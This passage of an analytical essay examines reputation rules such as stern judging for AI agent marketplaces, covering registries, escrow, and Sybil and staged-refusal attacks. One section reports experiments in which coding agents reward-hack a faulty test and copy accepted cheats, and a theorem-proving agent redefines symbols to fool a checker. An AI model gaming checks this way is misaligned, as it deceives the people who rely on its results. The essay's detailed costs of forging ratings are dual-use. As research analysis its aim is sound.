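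RepuNet agents can also cut ties with a disreputable agent instead of refusing it each time they meet. Since reputations change through encounters and gossip, cutting a tie need not count as a refusal on anyone's record. This avoids much of the problem that stern judging solves, as long as agents can choose their partners. The archive agent from the first section could do the same by ignoring requests from agents with bad records, if nobody logged them.

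### A learner among stern judges

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, SODE and RepuNet do not test stern judging. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it uses a small neural network instead of a language model. The network plays a donation game against opponents programmed to follow a fixed assessment rule, in one case stern judging. Donors can give any amount from nothing to the full donation, and recipients rate donors from 0 to 1. The stern judges take the recipient's own reputation into account, unlike the judges in the language-model experiments.

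The learner optimises only its own payoff. Nobody tells it what a rating means or rewards it for having a good one. It uses public acts and ratings to model how each opponent helps and judges others, then calculates how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its reputation and therefore the help it receives later.

Against two stern judges, this method learned to treat recipients differently depending on their reputation. In larger populations of 5 to 30 agents, it stayed at 93% to 95% of its benchmark. Standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from trial and error without tracing these effects, learned to treat everyone the same. Stern judging is harder to learn this way than simple standing because it penalises indiscriminate helping.

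This is evidence that a newcomer can learn how to act among stern judges without knowing the rule in advance. It doesn't show that a group of learners would adopt the rule, since the stern judges never changed. In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, the learner also exploited stern judges that were in good standing, because defecting against a cooperator gave the highest payoff.

Lin and colleagues also had the learner choose its own ratings of others, in a game where its opponents' generosity depended partly on their own reputations. The learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation when pairs could meet again, but only 79% when each pair met once, and in that case it gave every donor the same rating. An agent that will never meet a donor again gains little by judging that donor carefully, so a system for strangers probably has to prescribe or reward honest judgement.

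Earlier reinforcement-learning studies also had to add something to the game's payoffs. As Lin and colleagues summarise them, Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) gave learning agents public reputation labels, but the agents did not cooperate until the researchers added either fixed-strategy agents or an internal bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) had agents learn from publicly visible sanctions to classify behaviour as acceptable or not. Other methods scale an agent's reward by its reputation or let agents redistribute one another's rewards.

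### Mixed groups of people and AI agents

Language-model agents will often share a reputation system with people. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) summarises two mathematical models of this case. In these models, people copy successful strategies, while each AI agent never changes its strategy. The recipient's standing affects how an action is judged.

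With public reputations, AI agents promoted cooperation among people only if they were discriminators, which help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. Agents that helped everyone gave people a reason to defect, and agents that always refused could eliminate cooperation. A model like GPT-4o Mini, which helped even when the incentives were gone, might therefore do less for cooperation among people than its high cooperation rate suggests. Discriminating agents promoted cooperation less when AI agents had a fixed bad reputation and more when they had a fixed good one.

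The second model uses private opinions, which leave defectors with reputations close to everyone else's. Discriminating AI agents reduce this problem. They interact more often than people do, and the model assumes that people judge machines mainly by what they do, so dealings with AI agents help people tell defectors from cooperators. Both results depend on AI agents never changing their strategy. That may be reasonable for simple programs, but much less so for language models that can read and react to what other agents have done.

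### How an accepted cheat spreads

A public record lets agents see who behaved badly, but it also gives them bad behaviour to copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and was told not to tailor its code to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

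The agents could open a shared file of code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The labels applied to the code, so agents had no standing, and there were no recipients whose standing could matter.

Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted.

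Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, the file showed an accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated.

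This is probably because agents learn a working method from a cheat in the file, even if its label is bad, and they also seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission. Permission alone had a large effect. Of 68 agents that worked alone with nothing to copy, 30 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty file without that sentence.

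Warnings from other agents worked better, especially before the system had approved the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was already labelled as accepted. In a team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. These results suggest that gossip can help enforce rules but often fails to stop a cheat that has official approval.

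Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, though, all the agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, cheating carried over to a new problem when the agent continued in the same conversation, but hardly at all when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

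Something similar happened in a group of Google DeepMind agents that were trying to prove theorems. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The checker accepted proofs that did this, and the platform added them to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

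### What agents might learn from public sanctions

Vaid's agents had little to lose because a rejected submission, unlike a bad label in the donation game, didn't deprive them of future help. The experiments therefore show that a bad label by itself is a weak deterrent, but not that sanctions fail when they have consequences. They also show that the record should not also show agents how to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

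For the archive agent, faked help is a greater danger than refusal, since refusing takes no skill. Suppose an agent invents a plausible search result and gets a good label for it. In the equations for a shared record, the mistaken label matters only until the agent next acts as a donor. But if other agents can see the fake and copy it, correcting the first agent's label won't undo the damage.

Stern judging also makes the record harder to learn from. Among discriminators with 1% errors, few encounters end without help, and about two-thirds of those are justified refusals that earn the donor a good label. An agent that learned only from acts and labels would therefore see the community approve of most refusals, and a donor gives up nothing by refusing. To learn when refusing is justified, the agent would also have to see the recipient's standing at the time.

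## What would agents have to record to apply the rule?

To apply stern judging, agents need to know who helped or refused whom, and what standing the recipient had at that moment. Current systems mostly record who an agent is and how satisfied its customers were. They rarely record refusals, and they have no field for the recipient's standing at the time.

### Which party is the donor?

Between AI agents, the donor is the party that still has something to give and that the other party cannot force to give it. In a paid job, which party is the donor depends on whether the payment or the work comes first.

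| Dealing | Donor | Helping | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answers another's question for free | The agent that answers | Returns what it finds | Declines, or makes up an answer |
| One agent shares data with another | The agent that holds the data | Sends accurate data | Withholds or falsifies the data |
| A client pays before the work | The provider | Delivers the work | Keeps the fee and delivers nothing |
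| A provider works before payment | The client | Pays | Keeps the work without paying |

Suppose a job costs the provider 1, is worth 5 to the client and has a price of 2. If the client pays first, the provider already has the 2, so delivering costs it 1 and gives the client 5, as in the archive search. If the provider works first, the client can save 2 by not paying.

Escrow removes most of this temptation. Under Ethereum's *ERC 8183*, a draft standard for jobs between agents, the client locks up the payment, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. A provider that delivers earns 2 at a cost of 1, so it has a reason to deliver even without a reputation to protect. But the draft lets the client act as its own evaluator. Such a client is the donor again, because it can reject good work and take its money back.

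Agents also turn down work for ordinary reasons. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that asks another to do a task nearby and offers to pay for its time and energy. The second robot can decline if the price is too low or it has better work to do. The donation game doesn't include refusals of this kind. Suppose an agent receives ten requests from good agents for every one it can handle. If each rejection counted as a refusal, the agent would be labeled bad about 90% of the time, because under stern judging only its latest act matters. A registry would have to define which requests count, for example only those within the capacity an agent has advertised.

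### Five facts about each act

For each act, the registry needs the donor, the recipient, the recipient's standing at that moment, whether the donor helped and, if it didn't, whether it refused deliberately.

Observers need to know the recipient's standing at the time the donor acted. Suppose a donor refuses a bad recipient, but the observer looks up the recipient only after the recipient's own next act as a donor. That act has replaced the old label, and among discriminators with 1% errors the new label is good 98% of the time, so the observer would condemn nearly every justified refusal. If all lookups were this late, the labels observers saw would be unrelated to the ones donors had acted on. The equation for g, the share of agents in good standing, would then be the same as for independent private opinions, and g would fall to 1/2 even though everyone shared one record. If half the lookups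 were late, g would be 0.88.

Stern judging doesn't strictly need the fifth fact, because it works in the models even though failed help counts as a refusal. But AI agents may fail often. If 10% of attempts to help time out and observers misjudge 1% of acts, g, the share of agents in good standing, is about 0.90. Leaving genuine failures off the record would raise it to 0.99.

The donor can't be the only one to say which failures are genuine. A defector that never helped anyone could call every refusal of a good agent a time-out and every refusal of a bad agent deliberate. Nearly all its recorded acts would then earn good labels.

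### What current systems hold

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents from different operators send one another tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. ERC-8004, live since January 2026, is a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. These registries give agents identities and let clients post feedback on them. "Know Your Agent" is a loose name for checks on an agent's identity and permissions. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* defines them as establishing which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits.

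The table shows what each provides. The Know Your Agent column follows the design that *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends to public services and businesses.

| Fact the registry needs | A2A agent card | A2A task record | ERC-8004 feedback | Know Your Agent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Name and, optionally, provider and signature | Known to both parties | The rated agent's number | The service making the check |
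| Recipient | No | No dedicated field | The client's account address | The requesting agent's operator and user |
| Recipient's standing at the time | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the donor helped | No | Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | A number, with optional tags | A receipt if the request goes through |
| Whether a refusal was deliberate | No | Partly | No | A reason given to the requester |

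An A2A task record comes closest to recording a refusal. Google Cloud's reference for the protocol's fields, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists separate states for a task that failed and one that the agent rejected. However, "rejected" covers both an agent that can't do the task and one that won't, and the protocol doesn't publish the outcome to third parties. Tasks and messages can carry custom metadata, so developers could add the recipient's standing and the reason for a refusal without redesigning the protocol.

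Know Your Agent checks cover identity and permissions, not how an agent has treated others. In Loosemore's design, a service checks the operator's signature, what the user has permitted and its own limits on the action. An agent could pass all three checks after cheating every other agent it had met. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) describes a naming system that verifies an agent's operator and whether its software or ownership has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the system. Such checks are still useful because agents can't use a label unless they can tell whom it belongs to.

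Some commercial products go further. Experian's includes a registry that tracks agents' behaviour and other risk signals, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Experian launches Agent Trust for AI-led commerce* (2026). The registry could supply each agent's standing, though a risk score may not account for whom an agent refused to help.

### Refusals leave little trace

The first draft of the registry standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), had the provider authorise the client's feedback on accepting a task, so a provider that declined at the outset left no record. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, worked the same way.

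The live registry no longer requires this authorisation. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that anyone with an Ethereum wallet can post feedback, except the agent's owner or an approved operator. A client can now complain about a refusal, but the complaint comes from the agent whose standing is in question. The provider can append a reply with its reasons, but replies don't change the average rating.

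The escrow draft gives the provider no way to decline a job formally. A client can name a provider, set the price and fund the job without the provider's agreement. An unwilling provider can only let the deadline pass, and Ethereum suggests that an expired job could count as neutral or mildly negative for one of the parties. A provider could therefore lose standing for ignoring a known cheat's job, which is the main fault of image scoring.

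If a registry recorded help but not refusals, an agent that refused everyone would keep its first label. If that label was good, the agent would receive as much help as anyone without giving any, so no ratio of b to c would make cooperation stable. The rule would depend heavily on the label given to newcomers.

Donors could record their own refusals. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) proposes a format for signed records of machine decisions, which a donor could use to state whom it refused, that agent's standing and the reason. The signature would identify the issuer and reveal any later changes, but it wouldn't prove that the stated reason was true. A public log of refusals would reveal who had asked whom for help, which some operators would want to keep private.

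### One public record, many standings

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reader of ERC-8004 feedback chooses which reviewers and tags to include and gets back an average. ERC-8004 doesn't turn the feedback into a single standing, so two agents that trust different reviewers can disagree about a recipient even though they read the same record. For stern judging, this amounts to private assessment.

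The scales add to the disagreement. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some clients rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 can mean very good or terrible. Xiong and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agents received on different blockchains. Each chain may therefore act like one of the separate groups in the earlier models, where opinions across groups were no better than chance. (They also found widespread manipulation, but the problem of disagreement would remain if every review were honest.)

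Agents could reconstruct a recipient's standing at any past moment, because the blockchain keeps feedback in order and marks withdrawn entries without deleting them. They would first have to agree on which reviewers and tags to count, what formula to use, and where to set the cut-off between good and bad.

This works only for recipients that have a record. Ratings go only from clients to providers, so an agent that only hires others never acquires a standing. A client doesn't even have to be a registered agent. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback on Ethereum and that agents rarely rated one another. A provider would often have no way to tell whether refusing a client was justified.

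### When nobody hires an agent in bad standing

In the donation game, an agent judged bad soon gets another turn as donor and can regain a good reputation with one good act. A provider in a market gets that chance only if someone asks it for work.

Suppose a bad agent acts as a donor only h times as often as a good one, and let G be the chance that an act earns a good label. The number of agents losing their good labels then equals the number regaining them when

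g(1 − G) = h(1 − g)G.

With a 1% error rate, g falls from 0.98 when h is 1 to about 0.84 when h is 0.1, and to 0.41 when h is 0.01. If nobody ever deals with a bad agent, each error is permanent, so every agent eventually ends up in bad standing. These figures assume that all agents are willing discriminators.

In OB-David's data, about 95% of the roughly 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum had no recorded client by June 2026. Many were placeholders that may never have offered a service, so this doesn't show that clients avoid badly rated agents. But an agent that wanted to redeem itself through this registry would need one of the few clients that leave feedback.

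Stern judging can make it harder for a provider to recover from a bad label. The donation game has no hiring, so the registry has to decide whether hiring a provider with a bad label counts as helping it. If it does, any client that hires the provider gets a bad label too. One solution is to exempt small trial jobs. For providers with low reputations, the escrow draft suggests either blocking them from jobs or requiring higher budgets or extra safeguards. Only the second policy lets them improve their reputations by doing more work.

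Existing systems also forgive more slowly than stern judging. An agent with ten ratings of 0 needs ninety ratings of 100 to bring its average to 90. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, keeps penalties attached to an agent's identity even if the agent cuts its link to the registry where it incurred them. This makes penalties harder to escape, but agents lose the prompt forgiveness that keeps most agents in good standing in the models.

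### One label for different tasks and stakes

*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that reputation has to be specific to a context, since an agent may be good at reviewing code but bad at creative writing. Quicknode similarly argues for separate tags, giving the example of a coding agent that scores 90 for quality and 40 for cost.

Stern judging is a further reason to record competence separately from cooperation. An agent's poor translations are a good reason not to hire it as a translator, but not to refuse its request for an archive search. If a registry combined the two records, agents would punish incompetence as if it were defection and, under stern judging, would also punish anyone who helped the incompetent agent.

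A single label also doesn't record the size of each act, so a long record of small favours is weak evidence that an agent will do a large one. Among discriminators, a good label is worth b, the benefit of being helped, until the agent next acts as a donor. With b at 5 and 1% errors, helping raises the chance of a good label by 97 percentage points, so an agent gains from helping only if it costs less than about 4.85. Suppose a provider that normally does jobs costing it 1 takes payment in advance for a job that will cost it 20. It gains by keeping the money and not doing the job, even if the client would have gained 100 from the work.

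Tomašev and colleagues instead propose signed credentials, each covering something specific, such as a completed transaction or proficiency at a task. These handle differences in competence well, but each agent holds and presents its own, so it could leave out any that reflect badly on it. Stern judging would still need a separate record of conduct that the agent couldn't edit.

### A translation agent and a disputed record

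Suppose several operators let their agents exchange services for free. A research agent asks a translation agent to translate a manual. The translator would lose 1 unit of payoff by helping, and the research agent would gain 5. The latest entry in the research agent's record is a complaint that it ignored a request from an agent in good standing. The research agent's operator replies that the server was down.

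The translator doesn't know whether observers will accept this excuse. If it ends up with a good label, it will later receive help worth 5. Ignoring errors, its payoffs are as follows.

| Translator's decision | Observers treat the research agent as good, under either rule | Observers treat it as bad, under stern judging | Observers treat it as bad, under simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 4 | −1 | 4 |
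| Refuses | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the translator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it refuses under stern judging, because helping is worth 1.5 on average and refusing is worth 2.5. Under simple standing it helps, because helping is worth 4 and refusing 2.5. The translator should refuse once the chance that observers will treat the research agent as bad exceeds 40% under stern judging, or 80% under simple standing.

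A registry that locked in the research agent's standing at the time of the request would remove this uncertainty. Under either rule, the translator would help if the standing was good and refuse if it was bad. If it refused because the standing was bad, it would keep its good label even if the operator later proved that the server had been down.

### The cost of punishing those who help

Fixing the standing protects the translator, but the research agent still goes without its translation if the registry has wrongly labelled it bad. Among discriminators with 1% errors, about 2% of agents are in bad standing, all because of errors, and stern judging gives other agents a strong reason to refuse them. An agent that passes requests between many others would have to be especially careful, because each client whose standing is uncertain puts the agent's own standing at risk. In the translation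 example, such an agent would turn away a client that had a 55% chance of being treated as good.

The person behind the agent may suffer most. The research agent's user has refused nobody, yet can't get the manual translated because of an earlier dispute between two programs. Loosemore argues that a service should give a reason when it turns an agent away and that people should be able to challenge the outcome. A service could also turn away the agent but let its user apply directly, which would matter a great deal for benefits or health care. Direct application is harder when the service exists only for agents.

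The case for accepting these drawbacks is that exclusion has little effect if a bad agent can always find someone willing to serve it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators may need the power to exclude agents that break the rules, and perhaps to ban dealings with unregistered ones. Stern judging gives each provider its own reason to enforce an exclusion, so no authority has to check every deal. It also makes indiscriminate helping less profitable, which probably explains why it led to more cooperation than simple standing in the shared-label simulations by Pires and colleagues.

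How much that advantage matters for AI agents depends on whether indiscriminate helping would spread among them. Defectors come out ahead only when agents that help everyone are common, so a few such providers do little harm if operators keep their agents' policies mostly fixed instead of copying whoever earns more. A market could then exempt essential services from the penalty for helping bad agents, as long as other providers didn't start claiming the exemption for profit.

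## Can an agent fabricate a good standing, or a rival's bad one?

An agent can easily fabricate both its own good standing and a rival's bad one on any open registry that counts reports from identities nobody has vouched for. Stern judging doesn't prevent this, and it gives forgers another method. It labels an agent good for refusing to help a bad recipient, and a forger's operator can supply the bad recipient.

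### One operator, many identities

Sybil identities look independent, but one party secretly controls them. Some computer networks guard against a faulty machine by relying on several machines at once, a protection that fails if one party is behind many of them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the parties' resources are and how well they coordinate. The problem applies readily to AI agents, since an operator can run a hundred copies of a program almost as easily as one.

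According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation formula can rule out an advantage from puppets. A formula is symmetric if swapping the participants' names only swaps their scores, so that a score depends only on the pattern of reports.

An operator can get a better score under a symmetric reputation function by copying the network. Suppose agent A scores lower than agent B. A's operator creates enough puppet identities to reproduce the whole network, including every report in it, with one puppet in B's position. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so a symmetric function must give that puppet the same score as B. According to the lecture slides of Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the result holds even if the attacker can add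 only one identity.

The theorem doesn't cover a function that gives everyone the same score, which is safe but useless. It also assumes that an attacker can create identities freely and divide the trust it has received among them. It doesn't rule out asymmetric functions, which treat some identities as special, for example by following trust outwards from a chosen starting point. Loiseau gives the example of PathRank, under which an agent can't use puppets to improve its score or rank.

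That protection may still be too weak. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can profit even if none of its puppets outscores it. Many puppets with modest scores can each ask for help, and under some asymmetric functions the total they receive can grow without limit relative to what the attacker contributed.

Stern judging is symmetric, meaning that a label depends on what the donor did and on the recipient's label, not on who either of them is. If a registry applied the rule to every recorded act, the copying argument would apply, because puppets that replayed honest agents' acts among themselves would get the same labels as those agents.

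An asymmetric reputation system, which rates providers from a particular buyer's point of view, can make manipulation more expensive. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. They rated providers for each buyer using payments by other buyers who shared a provider with that buyer. Under their best method, putting a fake provider at the top of the list for all 813 buyers in their test would cost about $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. A simpler method, which counted how many buyers with a shared provider had paid the candidate, could be manipulated for only $358, so using the buyer's point of view is not enough by itself to make manipulation expensive.

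Ratings that differ from buyer to buyer are a problem for stern judging because they amount to private assessment. To avoid this, observers would have to use the same starting point.

### Four conditions that a real registry failed

Xiong and colleagues examined how much protection the ERC-8004 registries offer in practice. They collected all registrations and feedback on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. Operators had registered 173,473 agents by then, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

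In their view, a score is trustworthy only if it meets four conditions:

- The ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move it as far as they like.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
- Manipulating it costs more than the manipulator stands to gain.

The registry met none of these. The mixed scales described earlier violate the first. The second fails because the default summary is a plain average and the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

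Capping ratings at 100 would not help much. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. One more rating was enough for the median agent on each blockchain, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer, because most agents have few ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
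| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The evidence row shows how badly the registry failed the third condition. Xiong and colleagues counted feedback as having evidence if it came with either a claimed proof of payment or a reference to a specific task. They also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but a reader of the registry can't tell them from reviewers who made everything up.

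Claimed payment proofs didn't help either. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback with a claimed proof and the same share of the feedback with no evidence. The registry doesn't check the proofs, so reviewers can enter whatever they like.

On the fourth condition, the median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received $0.70, which is 259 times the median cost of moving a score past 90. Manipulation could therefore be worthwhile, but this comparison does not show that it has been, and Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether agents with inflated scores win more business. The ERC-8004 specification warns readers against averaging everybody's feedback, but they do not yet have a reliable way to choose which reviewers to count.

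### How reliable is the Sybil count?

The cost figures depend only on transaction fees and arithmetic, but the test used to count Sybil identities could miss some and wrongly include others.

A new blockchain account needs some currency before it can pay a transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent each reviewer this currency, which account first funded that sender, and so on back to a source. They grouped reviewers that shared a source, even across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybil identities.

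Cryptocurrency exchanges are the most obvious source of false alarms. Thousands of unrelated customers may withdraw their first funds from the same exchange account, which would make it look as if one party controlled all of their accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send funds) from the possible sources, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives new users a little currency could cause the same problem.

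On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers wrote just under three pieces of feedback each, compared with about 11 for the others. Unrelated exchange customers trying out the registry could easily produce this pattern, but so could disposable puppet accounts.

The evidence of coordination is stronger on BNB Smart Chain, where a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback on 312 agents. That is about three-quarters of all feedback on the blockchain, and 73% of it gave a score of exactly 70. The cluster was almost certainly automated, but the intent to deceive is less clear, since 70 is an odd score to give an agent you want to promote. Removing flagged feedback raised the median score by 9.1 points among agents on this blockchain that had other feedback left. On Ethereum it lowered the median by 11 points, which fits self-promotion better.

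The test can also miss puppets. One party on Base funded 80 reviewers through a smart contract, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the reviewers then made no further transactions. The main test ignores contracts as sources of funding, so Xiong and colleagues found this group by tracing who had operated the contract. An attacker could also fund each puppet through a separate exchange withdrawal, which would hide it among the exchange's real customers.

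The percentages therefore measure how many reviewers share a source of funds, and common control is only one possible reason for that. I would not take the Ethereum figure to mean that three-quarters of reviewers there are fake. But the case against trusting the registry doesn't depend on the exact share, because anyone can forge a rating for a few cents or less.

### Staged refusals

With a shared record and a 1% error rate, a defector is normally in good standing only about 3% of the time, because it rarely gets the chance to refuse a recipient in bad standing.

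The defector's operator can change this by running a second agent, a puppet, and keeping it in bad standing. The puppet asks for help, the defector refuses, and the registry gives the defector a good label, though neither agent has given up anything. A label changes only when its holder acts as a donor, so the puppet only has to refuse one good agent and then never act as a donor again.

Let s be the share of the defector's recorded acts that are staged refusals. If it stages them at random times, the share of the time it spends in good standing is

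s(1 − a) + (1 − s)[ga + (1 − g)(1 − a)],

or about 0.99s + 0.03(1 − s) with 1% errors. With b at 5 and c at 1, a defector that stages half its acts earns 2.52 per partner, still well below a discriminator's 3.88. Defection starts to pay when about 79% of its recorded acts are staged, or nearly four staged refusals for each real one. At 90%, it earns 4.42.

The threshold falls to 48% if b is twice c and rises to 89% if b is ten times c. It never reaches 100%, so no ratio of benefit to cost protects the discriminators if staging is free and unlimited.

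A defector needs far fewer staged acts if it times them well. Stern judging counts only the latest act, so the defector can stage one refusal right after each real one. Only half of its record is then staged, but it is in good standing 99% of the time when it next needs help, and it earns 4.90.

The fee needed to deter staged refusals also depends on their timing. If the defector stages them at random times, a fee of about 6% of the cost of helping, charged per recorded act, removes the profit. If it times them well, the fee has to be about 102% of that cost. A piece of feedback on Base costs $0.0027, so well-timed staging would be profitable there whenever an honest act of help costs more than about a quarter of a cent.

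Agents that copy whoever earns more would all end up staging refusals, and nobody would help anybody. About 99% of labels would still be good, so someone who monitored only the registry's labels would think that agents were cooperating more than ever.

Staged refusals are hard to deal with because the record contains no false statement. The puppet did ask, it was in bad standing, and the defector did refuse. Signed receipts and honest observers would confirm all of this. The record omits only the fact that both agents have the same operator.

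### Staged help

Puppets can also pretend to help one another. All four basic rules, including image scoring, approve of helping a good recipient, so staged help works against all of them. The table shows which staged acts earn a good label and how much randomly timed staging it takes to make defection profitable, with b = 5, c = 1 and a 1% error rate.

| Assessment rule | Refusing a bad puppet | Helping a good puppet | Discriminator's payoff | Share of acts a defector must stage |
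|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Good | 3.88 | 79% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 3.88 | 79% |
| Image scoring | Bad | Good | 1.33 | 26% |
| Shunning | Bad | Good | 1.33 | 26% |

Image scoring and shunning give no credit for staged refusals, but a forger can beat these rules with much less staging. Honest discriminators are in good standing only a third of the time under them, so a forged good standing gives a bigger advantage over honest discriminators. Immunity to staged refusals is therefore a poor reason to return to image scoring.

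Four of the leading eight rules, including standing and judging, do better here because a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad. A defector therefore cannot clear its name after a real refusal by staging another one, but it can still stage help, which restores a good label under all eight rules.

The two kinds of staging differ most in what evidence a registry could demand. If the registry credited an archive search only after checking that it had been run, each act of staged help would lower the defector's payoff by 1. A defector that staged one after every real refusal would then earn 3.90, almost exactly what a discriminator earns. A refusal produces no work to check, so staging one would still not reduce the defector's payoff. Of the basic rules, only stern judging and simple standing let a defector regain good standing through staged refusals.

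Proof of payment is a weaker check than proof of work, because money that moves between an operator's own accounts stays with the operator. In the model of Ramji and colleagues, such a payment costs only the transaction fee, which they put at $0.017 on average. The median payment in their data was $0.01, and for jobs that small, faking a payment after each refusal would cost more than doing the work honestly. But for a job that costs the provider a dollar, faking the payment would be much cheaper than doing the work.

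### False accusations

An attacker can also use puppets to give a rival a bad label. A puppet in good standing can falsely report that the rival refused to help it. A puppet in bad standing can instead thank the rival for help it never gave, which looks like praise but hurts the rival because stern judging gives a bad label to anyone who helps an agent in bad standing.

| Puppet's false report about an honest agent | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
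|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refused a good puppet | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| The agent helped a bad puppet | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The second report can even be true. If the rival answers every request without checking the sender, like the indiscriminate archive agent described earlier, the attacker can have a bad puppet request a search and then report that the rival ran it.

Under stern judging, one false report is enough to put an agent in bad standing, however long its good record is, because the latest entry decides the label. With an average of capped ratings, it would take 171 ratings of zero to push the agent with 1,552 ratings below 90. The victim can recover just as quickly by helping one good agent, but an attacker that files a new report after each of the victim's acts could keep it in bad standing about 99% of the time. The other three rules have the same weakness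 in their simple two-label form.

The rules differ in how a false report affects agents other than the victim. Suppose a donor knows from its own dealings that the victim is honest, but the shared record lists the victim as bad. Under simple standing, the donor can help and keep its good label, so helping leaves it about 1 worse off than refusing. Under stern judging, the donor also loses its good label if it helps, which leaves it about 5.8 worse off in total. If it helps anyway, the next discriminator it asks will refuse it, so the false report harms a second honest agent.

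Under stern judging, honest agents thus carry out the attack by refusing to help the victim. A donor who refuses keeps what it would have given up to help and gets a good label, so it has little reason to question the report. Simple standing also gives a good label for refusing, but it doesn't give a bad one for helping, so a victim with a few well-informed partners can keep dealing with them.

The same leniency benefits real defectors, since neither rule distinguishes a wrongly accused agent from a guilty one. The extra penalty in stern judging makes it more effective at excluding both. Whether that is an advantage depends on how many bad labels are deserved. In the evolutionary models, discriminators get bad labels only through rare, random errors, and defectors deserve nearly all of theirs. On a registry where a false report costs a fraction of a cent, competitors could produce far more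 undeserved bad labels than random errors would.

An accusation can do damage even if only some observers believe it. Under stern judging, a donor that then meets the victim loses standing with the believers if it helps and with the doubters if it refuses.

A registry could rule out accusations by recording only positive events. Ramji and colleagues, for example, base their ratings on completed payments, so a rival has no way to enter a complaint. But such a registry would also omit the refusals that stern judging needs.

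## Can an agent launder or discard a bad standing?

An agent can discard a bad standing by taking a new name, if names are easy to get and newcomers start with a good label. Under stern judging it may not need a new name, because one good act restores the old name's good standing, even if the act was small and the earlier betrayal was large.

### Four ways around a record

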